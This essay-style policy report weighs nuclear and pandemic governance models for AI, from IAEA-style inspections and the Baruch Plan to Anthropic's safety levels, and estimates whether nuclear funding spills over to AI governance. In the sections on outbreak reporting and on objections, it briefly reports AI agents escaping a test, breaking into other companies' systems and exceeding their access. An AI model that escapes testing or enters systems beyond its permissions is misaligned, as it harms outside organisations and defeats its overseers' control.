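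A growing AI field could help keep nuclear experts employed, since those who can no longer find treaty work may prefer designing AI inspections to leaving policy altogether. It could also worsen the shortage. Governments can copy the IAEA's statute without reducing the supply of experts, but a specialist who tests AI models full-time is no longer available to prepare for missile talks with Beijing. Secondments, part-time advising and training more people would reduce this conflict.

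## When do nuclear and pandemic models mislead AI governance?

Copying an institution's design takes little effort, but it can do harm if it leads governments to regulate the wrong thing or to make an offer their rivals are bound to refuse. Governments have made both mistakes with nuclear technology itself.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review into four problem areas. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and officials first tried to control nuclear technology, and others borrow ideas about rivalry and deterrence. The rest consider how to design international bodies and agreements, often with the IAEA in mind, or look at national safety rules such as those for nuclear power plants.

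Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly attack the proposals for international bodies, on the grounds that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Hatz answers that much of the research doesn't need them to be alike. She found authors using nuclear history in three other ways:

- **As a source of concepts.** "Mutual assured AI malfunction" adapts nuclear deterrence. A state might not try to dominate AI if it knew that rivals could sabotage its data centres.
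- **As a warning.** The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will later buy them time.
- **As a wider range of options.** In 1946 the United States formally proposed putting atomic energy under international control, so a similar proposal for AI chips is at least not unheard of.

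Hatz is right that a failed or unsuitable nuclear policy can still teach something. But her evidence covers how authors use the analogy, and doesn't show that it led anyone to a better decision. She also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so she was less likely to count people who had studied nuclear history and found little to use.

Even the warnings from nuclear history need to be applied carefully. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied attempts to control nuclear technology between 1943 and 1951. They treat the whole period as close to a single observation because one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they focus more on how officials reasoned than on the outcome itself.

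### Rules made for a scarce material

Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in the Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that IAEA-style safeguards would fail for AI because AI is essentially software.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has sought agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly that basis. AI models have no such line, since a model that helps chemists design a medicine might also help a terrorist make a poison.

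The American AI diffusion rule of January 2025 shows the problem. It required licences for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, treating them somewhat like enriched uranium, but exempted published weights because anyone could download them. As published models improved, licensing the unpublished ones could protect less, and American officials had no say over what Chinese developers published. The Trump administration never enforced the licensing requirement.

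*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of uranium, an input that suppliers can reliably withhold, because smugglers already move chips and China may in time learn to make its own. That claim is too strong for the next few years, because one company in Taiwan still makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. The article's argument about older models is better. If freely available ones are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controlling the newest chips will not prevent those uses. Rules modelled on nuclear material controls therefore suit the training of frontier models much better than the use of finished ones.

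### When companies hold the technology

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments produced two. In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda similarly write that only states can use nuclear weapons, whereas private citizens can use AI quite easily.

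The nuclear system has had the same blind spot. Inspectors and supplier groups watched governments, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network of businessmen that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya. The network became public only after Western governments stopped a shipment in October 2003. In April 2004, the UN Security Council required every state to pass laws against such private trafficking. People still dispute how much Pakistan's government knew.

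This objection applies mainly to arms control, because private companies own many of America's nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants, keeps at least two inspectors at each site and can fine the operator. Liability rules require operators to carry insurance. Hatz describes proposals to adapt this system for AI. One of them, "affirmative safety", would require a developer to show that certain risks were below a set threshold, so the regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

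Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable records for a new model. Governments could therefore copy nuclear regulation's institutional arrangements for AI years before anyone can produce the risk estimates those arrangements depend on.

Space law offers a way to bring companies under treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, which gives the state a reason to supervise them. Klyman and Piliero suggest making states similarly responsible for catastrophic AI systems. Such a rule would not require an international inspectorate, but governments would have to agree on who had caused the harm.

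### The arms-race frame

The US Energy Department wrote on social media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN," according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* The comparison is awkward because the United States built the bomb largely for fear that Germany would get one first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were not close to building one, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving.

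*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the arms race. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because most AI isn't a weapon. But some still find the older arms-race theory useful. A model that combines an arms race with a race for patents suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can backfire if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

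Once a nuclear state can retaliate after a surprise attack, extra warheads add little, which made a limit such as New START's 1,550 warheads tolerable. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI, where extending a lead might remain useful. A government that treats AI like the nuclear race may therefore find no natural point at which to stop.

It is unclear how much harm the nuclear language itself does. The US and Chinese governments had commercial and military reasons to compete over AI regardless of what anyone called it, and nobody seems to have measured whether the nuclear comparison changed any decisions. Some people, including Klyman and Piliero, also use Cold War history to argue for talks between the two governments.

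### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. That March a group of American advisers, with Robert Oppenheimer as their physicist, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry worldwide. This would simplify inspection, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

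Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version on 14 June. His main change was to add punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages as the control system came into operation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning nuclear weapons first and adding measures to enforce the ban afterwards.

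The order mattered because, during the stages of Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept outside control while only the United States had the bomb. Gromyko told the Security Council in February 1947 that the proposals were "one-sided" and meant to secure a monopoly for one country (UN Security Council, *106th meeting*, 1947). The UN commission had already approved its report containing the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the approval had no effect.

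A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his files. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet diplomats did add international inspection to their own proposal in the autumn of 1946, but this was shortly after a scientific adviser warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. The Americans were hardly more flexible. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Washington had lost whatever hope it had in the plan by mid-1946, and that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail.

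The Baruch Plan is therefore weaker evidence that inequality prevents agreements than people often suppose. But it does show how an unequal offer gives a government that doesn't want an agreement a respectable reason to refuse.

China could make the same complaint about a freeze on computing power, which would leave the United States with five times as much as China, according to the UN scientific panel's figures. Halving both countries' computing power would keep that ratio. Equal ceilings at China's present level would require the United States to give up 80% of its computing power, which no president is likely to accept. A limit on the size of any single training run would at least be the same for both countries, although the one with more chips could do more runs.

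### The unequal treaty that lasted

The NPT gives its members unequal rights. It recognises only the five states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. The others must forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

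This resentment has affected inspections. Brazil belongs to the NPT, but its 2008 defence strategy said it would accept no additions to the treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarming. This is one reason it has resisted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

Even so, about 190 states joined the NPT. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An unequal agreement may work if the strongest rivals agree on it and everyone else gets something worthwhile. An AI agreement that the United States and China designed together might survive similar complaints from the rest of the world, but one that the United States designed to preserve its lead over China would be closer to the Baruch Plan.

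### Atoms for Peace

When President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, he also wanted to share civilian nuclear technology. Until then, American policy had reserved nuclear technology almost entirely for military use. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the change to a fear that restricting commercial work would leave the United States behind. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, the American government released research, trained foreign scientists and helped other countries build reactors.

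Critics say the US Atoms for Peace program spread the means of making bombs. The United States supplied heavy water for the Canadian-built reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and trained many Indian nuclear scientists. The United States also gave Iran its first research reactor, which began operating in 1967.

The programme also had benefits. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, credit it with preparing the ground for effective nuclear governance. The IAEA had 13 years to gain experience before the NPT gave it a much larger job. They conclude that governments should create an AI agency early, before they have agreed on rules for it to enforce.

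Researchers disagree about how civilian nuclear technology affects proliferation overall. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. In 2017 the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions. Both findings could be right, since a country can receive training and a research reactor without building a power station.

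The "Chips for Peace" proposal adapts Eisenhower's bargain to AI. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep essential inputs from states that stayed out. Sharing chips needs particular care because a chip sent to a hospital could also be used to train a forbidden model. Access to a model over the internet would be a safer equivalent of reactor fuel, since the supplier could keep the weights and watch for misuse.

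Countries that rely on a foreign supplier worry about being cut off, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models were in June 2026. Their governments may prefer to build their own models, for much the same reason that several countries have insisted on enriching their own uranium.

### Biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Laboratory safety rules are meant to prevent researchers from starting an outbreak. American health agencies published guidance in 1984 that sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and need little more than a sink and careful habits. At level 3, they may work with tuberculosis, and fans draw air inwards so that germs don't drift out. At level 4, which is for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. A laboratory isn't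 supposed to handle a microbe without the containment that microbe requires.

Anthropic borrowed this idea in September 2023 for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels. A chess program would be at level 1. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it applied the level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

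Anthropic borrowed biosafety's graded levels and its practice of matching containment to danger, but much of biosafety had no counterpart in AI. A virologist usually knows that a virus is deadly before ordering a sample, whereas Anthropic has to train a model to find out what it can do, so it must choose the containment before it knows the danger. A biosafety level 4 laboratory also keeps its viruses inside, while Anthropic makes money by giving the public access to its models.

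The most important difference is who makes the safety decisions. In the United States, a laboratory's biosafety committee reviews many of its experiments, and government inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The government also pays for much of the research, so it can attach safety conditions to its grants. Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and decided which of them its models had reached. It doesn't depend on research grants, so a government would need some other way to make it comply.

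In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. It also dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on. But the change gave up the most important rule in biosafety, that work does not go ahead without adequate containment. Laboratories accept that rule partly because it applies to their competitors too. The pause was always likely to be dropped first, because a single company that adopts the levels voluntarily takes on restrictions its rivals don't face.

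Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI governance borrow more of the outside supervision used in biological research. Developers would assess a model's risks in secure facilities before releasing it, as scientists do for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. One agency would authorise laboratories and another could shut them down. These measures would not guarantee safety. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains.

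### When the patient can be hidden

Outbreak reporting works partly because a government or laboratory can't easily hide sick people for long. Patients go to hospitals, doctors talk to one another, and laboratories elsewhere can test samples. When an AI model misbehaves inside a company, the evidence may be activity logs that only the company can read. Outsiders found some of OpenAI's 2026 incidents because its agents had entered other organisations' systems, but they would have had little chance of finding a failure that stayed within OpenAI's own systems.

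A duty to report may do little unless somebody can check compliance. Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company $10 million in lost business, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it otherwise. If they do, the company loses the same $10 million and pays a fine. The expected cost of hiding the failure is then 0.1 × ($10 million + fine). Disclosure is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $90 million, but California's frontier AI law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

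Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the necessary fine to $10 million. Whistleblower protections could make discovery more likely, as could on-site inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Public-health reporting is a good model for what an AI incident report should contain and how quickly it should arrive, but nuclear regulation may be a better model for making sure companies send one.

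### Which objections also rule out a single tool?

Some differences between AI and nuclear technology would make an "IAEA for AI" unworkable but barely affect a hotline. Critics often write as if each difference counted equally against everything AI governance might borrow from nuclear governance.

| Objection | Copying a whole inspectorate | Borrowing one tool |
|---|---|---|
| People can copy models | Fatal for control of finished models | Rules out accounting for weights, but not counting chips |
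| Companies build AI | Serious, because companies must also comply | Leaves licensing, liability rules and on-site inspectors |
| AI has many harmless uses | Fatal for control of AI in general | Leaves rules for the largest training runs |
| Governments disagree about the danger | Probably fatal for now | Leaves hotlines and voluntary notifications |
| Limits would favour the leading country | Serious between the United States and China | Leaves tools that treat both alike, such as incident warnings |
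| Developers can hide failures | Serious without access to their records | Badly weakens self-reporting unless someone can check it |

One objection to using nuclear and pandemic models is that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and events might change this objection faster than the others. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states must agree that a threat is credible and define it before they will act together. In the same month, Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023) called many of the risks vague and speculative, unlike those of viruses and atomic bombs.

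The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can escape a test and break into another company, though this falls far short of a threat to humanity. Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is, so Stewart's argument still counts against an inspectorate with compulsory powers, but not against the incident channel, which the United States and China agreed to without settling that question.

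The variety of AI's uses is also a good reason not to put everything under one agency, and Grossi's doubts about overseeing AI worldwide support the same conclusion. A narrower rule covering very large training runs would not affect most users, but officials would have to keep revising the threshold as chips and software improved.

Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear model as a whole but would adopt individual tools from the Cold War. They suggest adapting the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea so that governments notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also want an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. But Hatz reports that governments that distrust each other will find simple safety technologies easier to share,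 because explaining a complex one may require its owner to reveal more.

The alternatives that critics prefer also have problems. Afina and Lewis recommend something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. That could work for AI models that companies keep on their own servers. But a regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded the way it can order a drug off the shelves, so copying is a problem for this approach too.

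They also suggest a body like the UN's climate panel, which governments have tried to create for AI more than once. The Global Partnership on AI, which Krawec proposed as a possible home for verification research, apparently began as one such attempt. Backovsky and Bryson report that the first Trump administration insisted on terms that kept the partnership from developing high-level norms or policy. The partnership's leaders then took this to mean that its experts shouldn't study governance at all. Bryson was one of those experts and plainly found the experience frustrating, so this account is partly a participant's complaint. The UN set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025.

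Backovsky and Bryson think people should copy the IAEA's independence and technical skill and worry less about whether uranium resembles software. In their example from 2003, IAEA inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, although the United States, the agency's largest funder, claimed it had. An AI body would need the same freedom to contradict Washington or Beijing. Its founders can promise that freedom in writing, but the IAEA had spent more than forty years building its reputation by 2003, and the United States still invaded Iraq.

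## Does the spillover justify more spending on nuclear and pandemic work?

The IAEA's reputation took decades of government money to build. A foundation or government now has to decide whether to fund more work of that kind or fund AI governance directly.

### How much time the older dangers have

If transformative AI arrives soon, there is less time for a nuclear war or pandemic to happen first. At the 0.5% yearly risk of war assumed earlier, nuclear work has about two-thirds less risk to reduce if AI arrives in fifteen years instead of fifty. The 0.5% is an informed guess. *Nuclear Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022) reports that Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative has put the yearly risk of a global nuclear catastrophe at about that level.

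Other guesses differ widely. A summary posted under *Nuclear weapons safety and security*, a career guide from the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a range of 0.01% to 2% a year. The table below applies Rohlfing's figure and the 2% figure to three dates by which, in Forethought's scenarios, AI systems do all AI research.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Years from the end of 2026 | Chance of nuclear war first, at 0.5% a year | At 2% a year |
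|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2035 | 9 | 4% | 17% |
| 2045 | 19 | 9% | 32% |

The yearly risk matters as much as the date superintelligence arrives, since nine years at 2% are more dangerous than nineteen years at 0.5%. Forethought think the yearly risk may rise shortly before superintelligence, because early AI could help people engineer pandemics and because great powers may be especially likely to fight then. If they are right, a short timeline lowers the value of nuclear and pandemic work less than it would if the yearly risk were constant.

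Some effects of nuclear and pandemic work, and of a nuclear war, could also persist after transformative AI arrives. One contributor to the online discussion *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects* compared AI work with research on feeding people after a nuclear war. They considered only about the next twenty years, partly because AI might arrive by then, but added that a nuclear war might lead to AI with worse values.

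A nuclear war might also ruin the chances of an AI agreement. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (Aird, 2022) reports a reviewer's view that even a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China would make cooperation on AI very hard. Aird was less sure, because governments founded both the League of Nations and the UN after terrible wars. He thought there was more than a 20% chance that two months of research would convince him that such an exchange, at least five years before transformative AI, would increase cooperation.

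### A break-even test

A simple formula shows how large the spillover would have to be. Let V be the value of a dollar spent directly on AI governance, and D the direct value of a dollar of nuclear or pandemic work. Let s be the share of V that the nuclear or pandemic dollar also yields as spillover. That dollar is then worth D + sV in total, and it beats a dollar of AI governance if:

D + sV > V, or equivalently D/V > 1 − s

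If s is 0.05, spending on nuclear work does more good than spending on AI governance only if its direct value, D, is more than 95% of the value of AI governance, V. If s is 0.3, the threshold falls to 70%. Suppose V is 100 and D is 80. A dollar of nuclear work is then worth 80 + 5 = 85 with the smaller spillover, which is less than V, and 80 + 30 = 110 with the larger one, which is more.

Spillover alone can't justify spending a dollar on nuclear work rather than on AI governance. If D were zero, the nuclear dollar would be worth sV, which is less than V unless s reaches 1, when the two are equal. For that to happen, a dollar given to missile experts would have to help AI governance as much as a dollar spent on it directly, which is hard to believe of any programme that nobody designed with AI in mind.

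The spillover therefore changes the decision only for people who already think the two kinds of spending are fairly close in value. If s is 0.3, those are people who put D/V between 0.7 and 1. Someone who thinks AI governance is ten times as valuable would switch only if s exceeded 0.9, and someone who already ranks nuclear work higher would choose it even without the spillover.

A short timeline makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a funder who expects transformative AI in fifty years puts D/V at 0.9, then shortens that forecast to fifteen years. If D falls in proportion to the risk of war and V stays the same, D/V drops to about 0.3, and s would have to exceed 0.7 to make up the difference.

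AI spending may have spillover of its own. Engineers who develop tamper-proof sensors for data centres might produce something that warhead inspectors can use. If a dollar of AI governance also yields a share t of D, the condition becomes:

D/V > (1 − s) / (1 − t)

A comparison that counts the benefits in one direction should also count them in the other. With s at 0.3 and t at 0.1, nuclear work needs a direct value of about 78% of V, instead of the 70% it would need if t were zero.

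Benefits could be double counted here too, as with the lives that preparedness might save from an AI-designed pathogen. If preventing a nuclear war preserves the chance of an AI agreement, that benefit belongs in D, because it would exist even if no nuclear expert ever worked on AI.

Nobody appears to have measured s, and estimates of D are extremely rough. Aldred reports that Aird tentatively estimated that people should spend between $200,000 and $100 million a year on the most extreme nuclear risks, a 500-fold range. Raising s from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the required D/V only from 0.95 to 0.7, so most funders' decisions depend far more on how they value the two causes than on the spillover.

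### When the spillover could be large

The spillover is probably largest where AI funding can't quickly buy the same skills or access. An AI institute can hire programmers and rent chips within months, but it can't train someone that quickly to recognise a hostile base commander's cover story. A grant also wouldn't give a private laboratory access to classified bomb designs, which is why Anthropic needed government specialists to test Claude for nuclear secrets. For a small team with skills like these, s might well be 0.3 or higher.

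Some legal bodies can also use extra money on both dangers. An additional American export control officer in Singapore could look for missing chips as well as check on machine tools. The State Department's nuclear risk centre could handle AI warnings with staff it already has on duty. But giving the IAEA more money for uranium inspections, however useful they are, would not give it the right to enter a data centre.

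A shortage of people could also raise s. Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than money if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, because there would be too little time to start projects and train researchers. An extra dollar of AI funding would then achieve less, so a nuclear programme that already had suitable people would yield a larger share of V. However, Forethought is considering tens of billions of dollars. Private nuclear grants have recently totalled tens of millions a year, and AI governance could probably still absorb that much.

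Average spillover can be very different from the spillover of the next dollar. Suppose the nuclear field spends $50 million a year and helps AI governance as much as $10 million of direct spending would, so its average s is 0.2. Much of that help might come from old treaties, published histories and people who will be there next year with or without new funding. If another $1 million paid for a few more reports, it might help AI governance only as much as $50,000 spent directly, and the s that matters to the funder would be 0.05.

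One of Aird's reviewers made a similar point without the numbers. A few more nuclear reports would add little to the huge number that AI researchers can already read. But few people know the nuclear field well, understand AI and will talk to people working on AI, so training one more might be valuable.

The next dollar can also be worth more than the average dollar. If an organisation is about to lose its last three people who have inspected a Russian missile base, paying to keep them could preserve knowledge that nobody else has. A funder should therefore ask what would be lost without the grant, and can't work that out from the field's total past usefulness to AI.

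### What it costs to let expertise decay

If, for illustration, a group of 100 experts lost 10% of its members each year and replaced none of them, 59 would remain after five years (100 × 0.9^5). The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* recommends ways to slow such losses in the American nuclear security workforce, including secondments, cross-training and recording what retiring staff know. These would be cheaper than keeping everyone employed, though a written record is a poor substitute for someone who can answer questions.

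Keeping the group at 100 would mean training ten replacements a year. If each costs $300,000, five years of training would cost $15 million and leave the group with 41 more experts than it would otherwise have. Suppose the only reason to spend this money is a 10% chance that a sudden AI agreement will require those experts. The spending breaks even if having all 41 available then would be worth $150 million, or about $3.7 million each. If only a quarter of them could do useful AI work, each of those who could would have to be worth nearly $15 million.

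That is a lot to spend, but an experienced team might be worth it if a crisis gave two governments a few weeks in which both would accept inspections. A slower agreement would leave time to train new inspectors, so the decay argument depends largely on the chance of a sudden one. The nuclear field could also use the same people for its own work in the meantime, which would greatly reduce the share of the cost that the AI benefit has to justify.

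### Suspicious convergence

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines a man called Oliver who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is also the best way to improve that, which gives her good reason to suspect that he simply likes opera.

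Lewis gives two reasons why the best choice for one goal is rarely the best for another. Maximising one goal usually means sacrificing some of the other. Even without a trade-off, luck and unrelated factors usually make a different option best for each goal. If there were 100 programmes and no relation between their nuclear and AI benefits, the one that did most to prevent nuclear war would have a 1% chance of also doing most for AI governance. Some relation between the benefits would raise that chance, but usually not enough to make a match likely.

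The warning applies fairly directly to nuclear specialists who have become worried about AI and conclude they should keep doing nuclear work. Two people told Aird that indirect benefits were a major reason, though not the only one, for their organisations' work on nuclear risk. One of them said it is relatively easy to reach the front of the nuclear field, that nuclear war gets the attention of senior policymakers, and that people can use the resulting connections for other purposes. Aldred relays similar advice from an unnamed person who knows Washington well. This is weak evidence, because the wording is so close that Aird and Aldred may be quoting the same person.

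Aird takes the indirect benefits seriously but worries that people who were already interested in nuclear risk will overestimate them. He worries more that they won't think to look for better places to learn the same skills. The alternatives he suggests include cybersecurity, less dramatic problems with current AI, national security more broadly, and perhaps climate change, since it involves difficult coordination between governments. A researcher who wants to understand AI incidents, for example, would probably learn more in a year on a cybersecurity team than by studying missile silos for as long.

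Aldred argues that nuclear research is useful training for AI governance, and says he considered whether he was making Oliver's mistake. He was recruiting for a nuclear research fellowship at Cambridge, so he had an interest in the answer. He claimed only that some people who could not yet get a job in AI governance would learn more from a summer of nuclear research than from an unrelated internship. They would practise research and learn how governments coordinate, though he admits that other knowledge and contacts would be more useful for AI. He wrote in 2022, before Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes, and his case looks weaker for anyone who can now work on AI directly.

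Supporters of nuclear work can answer Lewis by arguing that a programme can have the highest total value across both goals without being the best for either. Suppose one programme scores 100 for preventing nuclear war and 10 for AI governance, a second scores 10 and 100, and a third scores 70 on each. The third has the highest total, at 140 against 110 for each of the others. A good crisis line between Washington and Beijing might be such a programme. Lewis also accepts that work good for one cause is often fairly good for another, and that a biased person can still be right.

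This answer works only if the people giving it are willing to change what they fund. Someone who counts the AI benefits should move money towards inspector training, crisis communication and contacts with Chinese experts. Programmes to dispose of old plutonium should get less, unless their direct value is high enough to justify them. If funders favour the same projects as they did before they considered AI, the spillover is probably just an extra argument for decisions they had already made.

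### Three ways to spend the money

A funder has at least three options: maintain the nuclear or pandemic field, build tools and teams for checking AI agreements, or pay nuclear and health experts to work on AI. Some invented figures show how the ranking can change. Assume that a given sum buys 100 units of value in AI verification or 60 units of direct value in nuclear work, that s is 0.2, and that experienced inspectors are 20% more useful than other people the AI field could hire.

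| Use of the same sum | Nuclear benefit | AI benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the nuclear field | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Build AI verification directly | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hire inspectors who were leaving the nuclear field anyway | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Hire inspectors whose old posts then stay empty | −60 | 120 | 60 |

Hiring nuclear experts is the best or the worst option here, depending on what they would otherwise have done. An arms control specialist whom the State Department dismissed in 2025 might be a bargain. Taking an inspector from a short-staffed safeguards team could do more harm than good, and the AI funder would never see the cost. (The table also leaves out any nuclear spillover from the AI work and any AI spillover lost with the old posts.)

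People who want to maintain the nuclear field mostly defend it on its direct value. *Nuclear weapons safety and security* argues that a nuclear war would kill at least tens of millions of people, while only several hundred people contribute to decisions that affect the risk. That is a reasonable case for a high D, and it doesn't depend on AI. Pandemic work can be defended in a similar way, by the lives it saves during ordinary outbreaks.

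On the other side, *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that people who give great weight to the distant future should not divide their money between several causes, because the possible gains and losses from AI are so much larger. It accepts that each extra dollar may achieve less than the last, but argues that AI would still rank well above the next priority. Whether that is right depends on how fast the returns fall. If D/V starts at 0.4 and the value of an extra AI dollar then halves, D/V becomes 0.8, and nuclear work with s at 0.3 passes the break-even test.

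The argument for AI work in general also doesn't fully apply to AI verification, because engineers still have to invent much of the equipment and governments may never agree to use it. But a verification programme at least works on the right problem, and it can hire nuclear inspectors where their experience is useful and chip designers for other work. Krawec's proposal for an international research initiative would allow such a programme without a new treaty.

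The clearest published support for paying nuclear experts to work on AI comes from within the nuclear field. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Jones (2025) wants nuclear policy experts to help AI companies refine their safety policies and to invite company staff to workshops and informal diplomatic meetings. He admits that governments can't simply copy nuclear governance, and he doesn't compare nuclear experts with other people whom AI funders could hire. His article therefore gives stronger support for using existing nuclear expertise than for funding more of it. Few people seem to have publicly argued for paying epidemic specialists to work on AI governance.

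Small examples of this approach already exist, such as the workshops Case Lackner and Kara described. According to the biographies in VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), Case Lackner had been scientific secretary of a committee on nuclear security guidance, and Kara had led work on AI with biosecurity and nuclear experts.

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute funded a larger, one-day meeting in Washington for more than 60 people from the nuclear, AI and national security fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that policymakers often didn't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers knew too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there. Several speakers called this a translation problem. Some participants also doubted that an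 agency like the IAEA would suit AI, which is mildly reassuring because nuclear experts might be expected to recommend their own field's approach even if it didn't fit.

But most of the policy options from that meeting dealt with AI in nuclear weapons systems, such as limits on its role in launch decisions and special reliability tests. These would mainly reduce the risk of nuclear war, so most of their value belongs in D. A funder who wants nuclear experts to help govern frontier AI would have to ask for that specifically, for example by paying them to design a mock inspection of a data centre.

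Such work would also give the funder some evidence about s. The operator of a data centre could hide a forbidden training run while two teams inspected the site separately, one with experienced safeguards inspectors and one with only cybersecurity specialists. If the team with safeguards inspectors found the run much sooner, that would support paying to keep such inspectors, but if both teams did equally well, the funder could hire whoever was cheaper.

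Hiring nuclear experts without training new ones would eventually leave nobody to hire. An AI institute could reduce that problem by borrowing an inspector from the IAEA for two years, with a guaranteed job to return to, and paying the agency to train a replacement. Aird suggests that funders might count nuclear research done mainly for its lessons about AI as AI spending, and they could count this arrangement the same way. It would then have to compete for funding with other ways of governing AI, and a funder could approve it without believing that the rest of the nuclear budget has any spillover.
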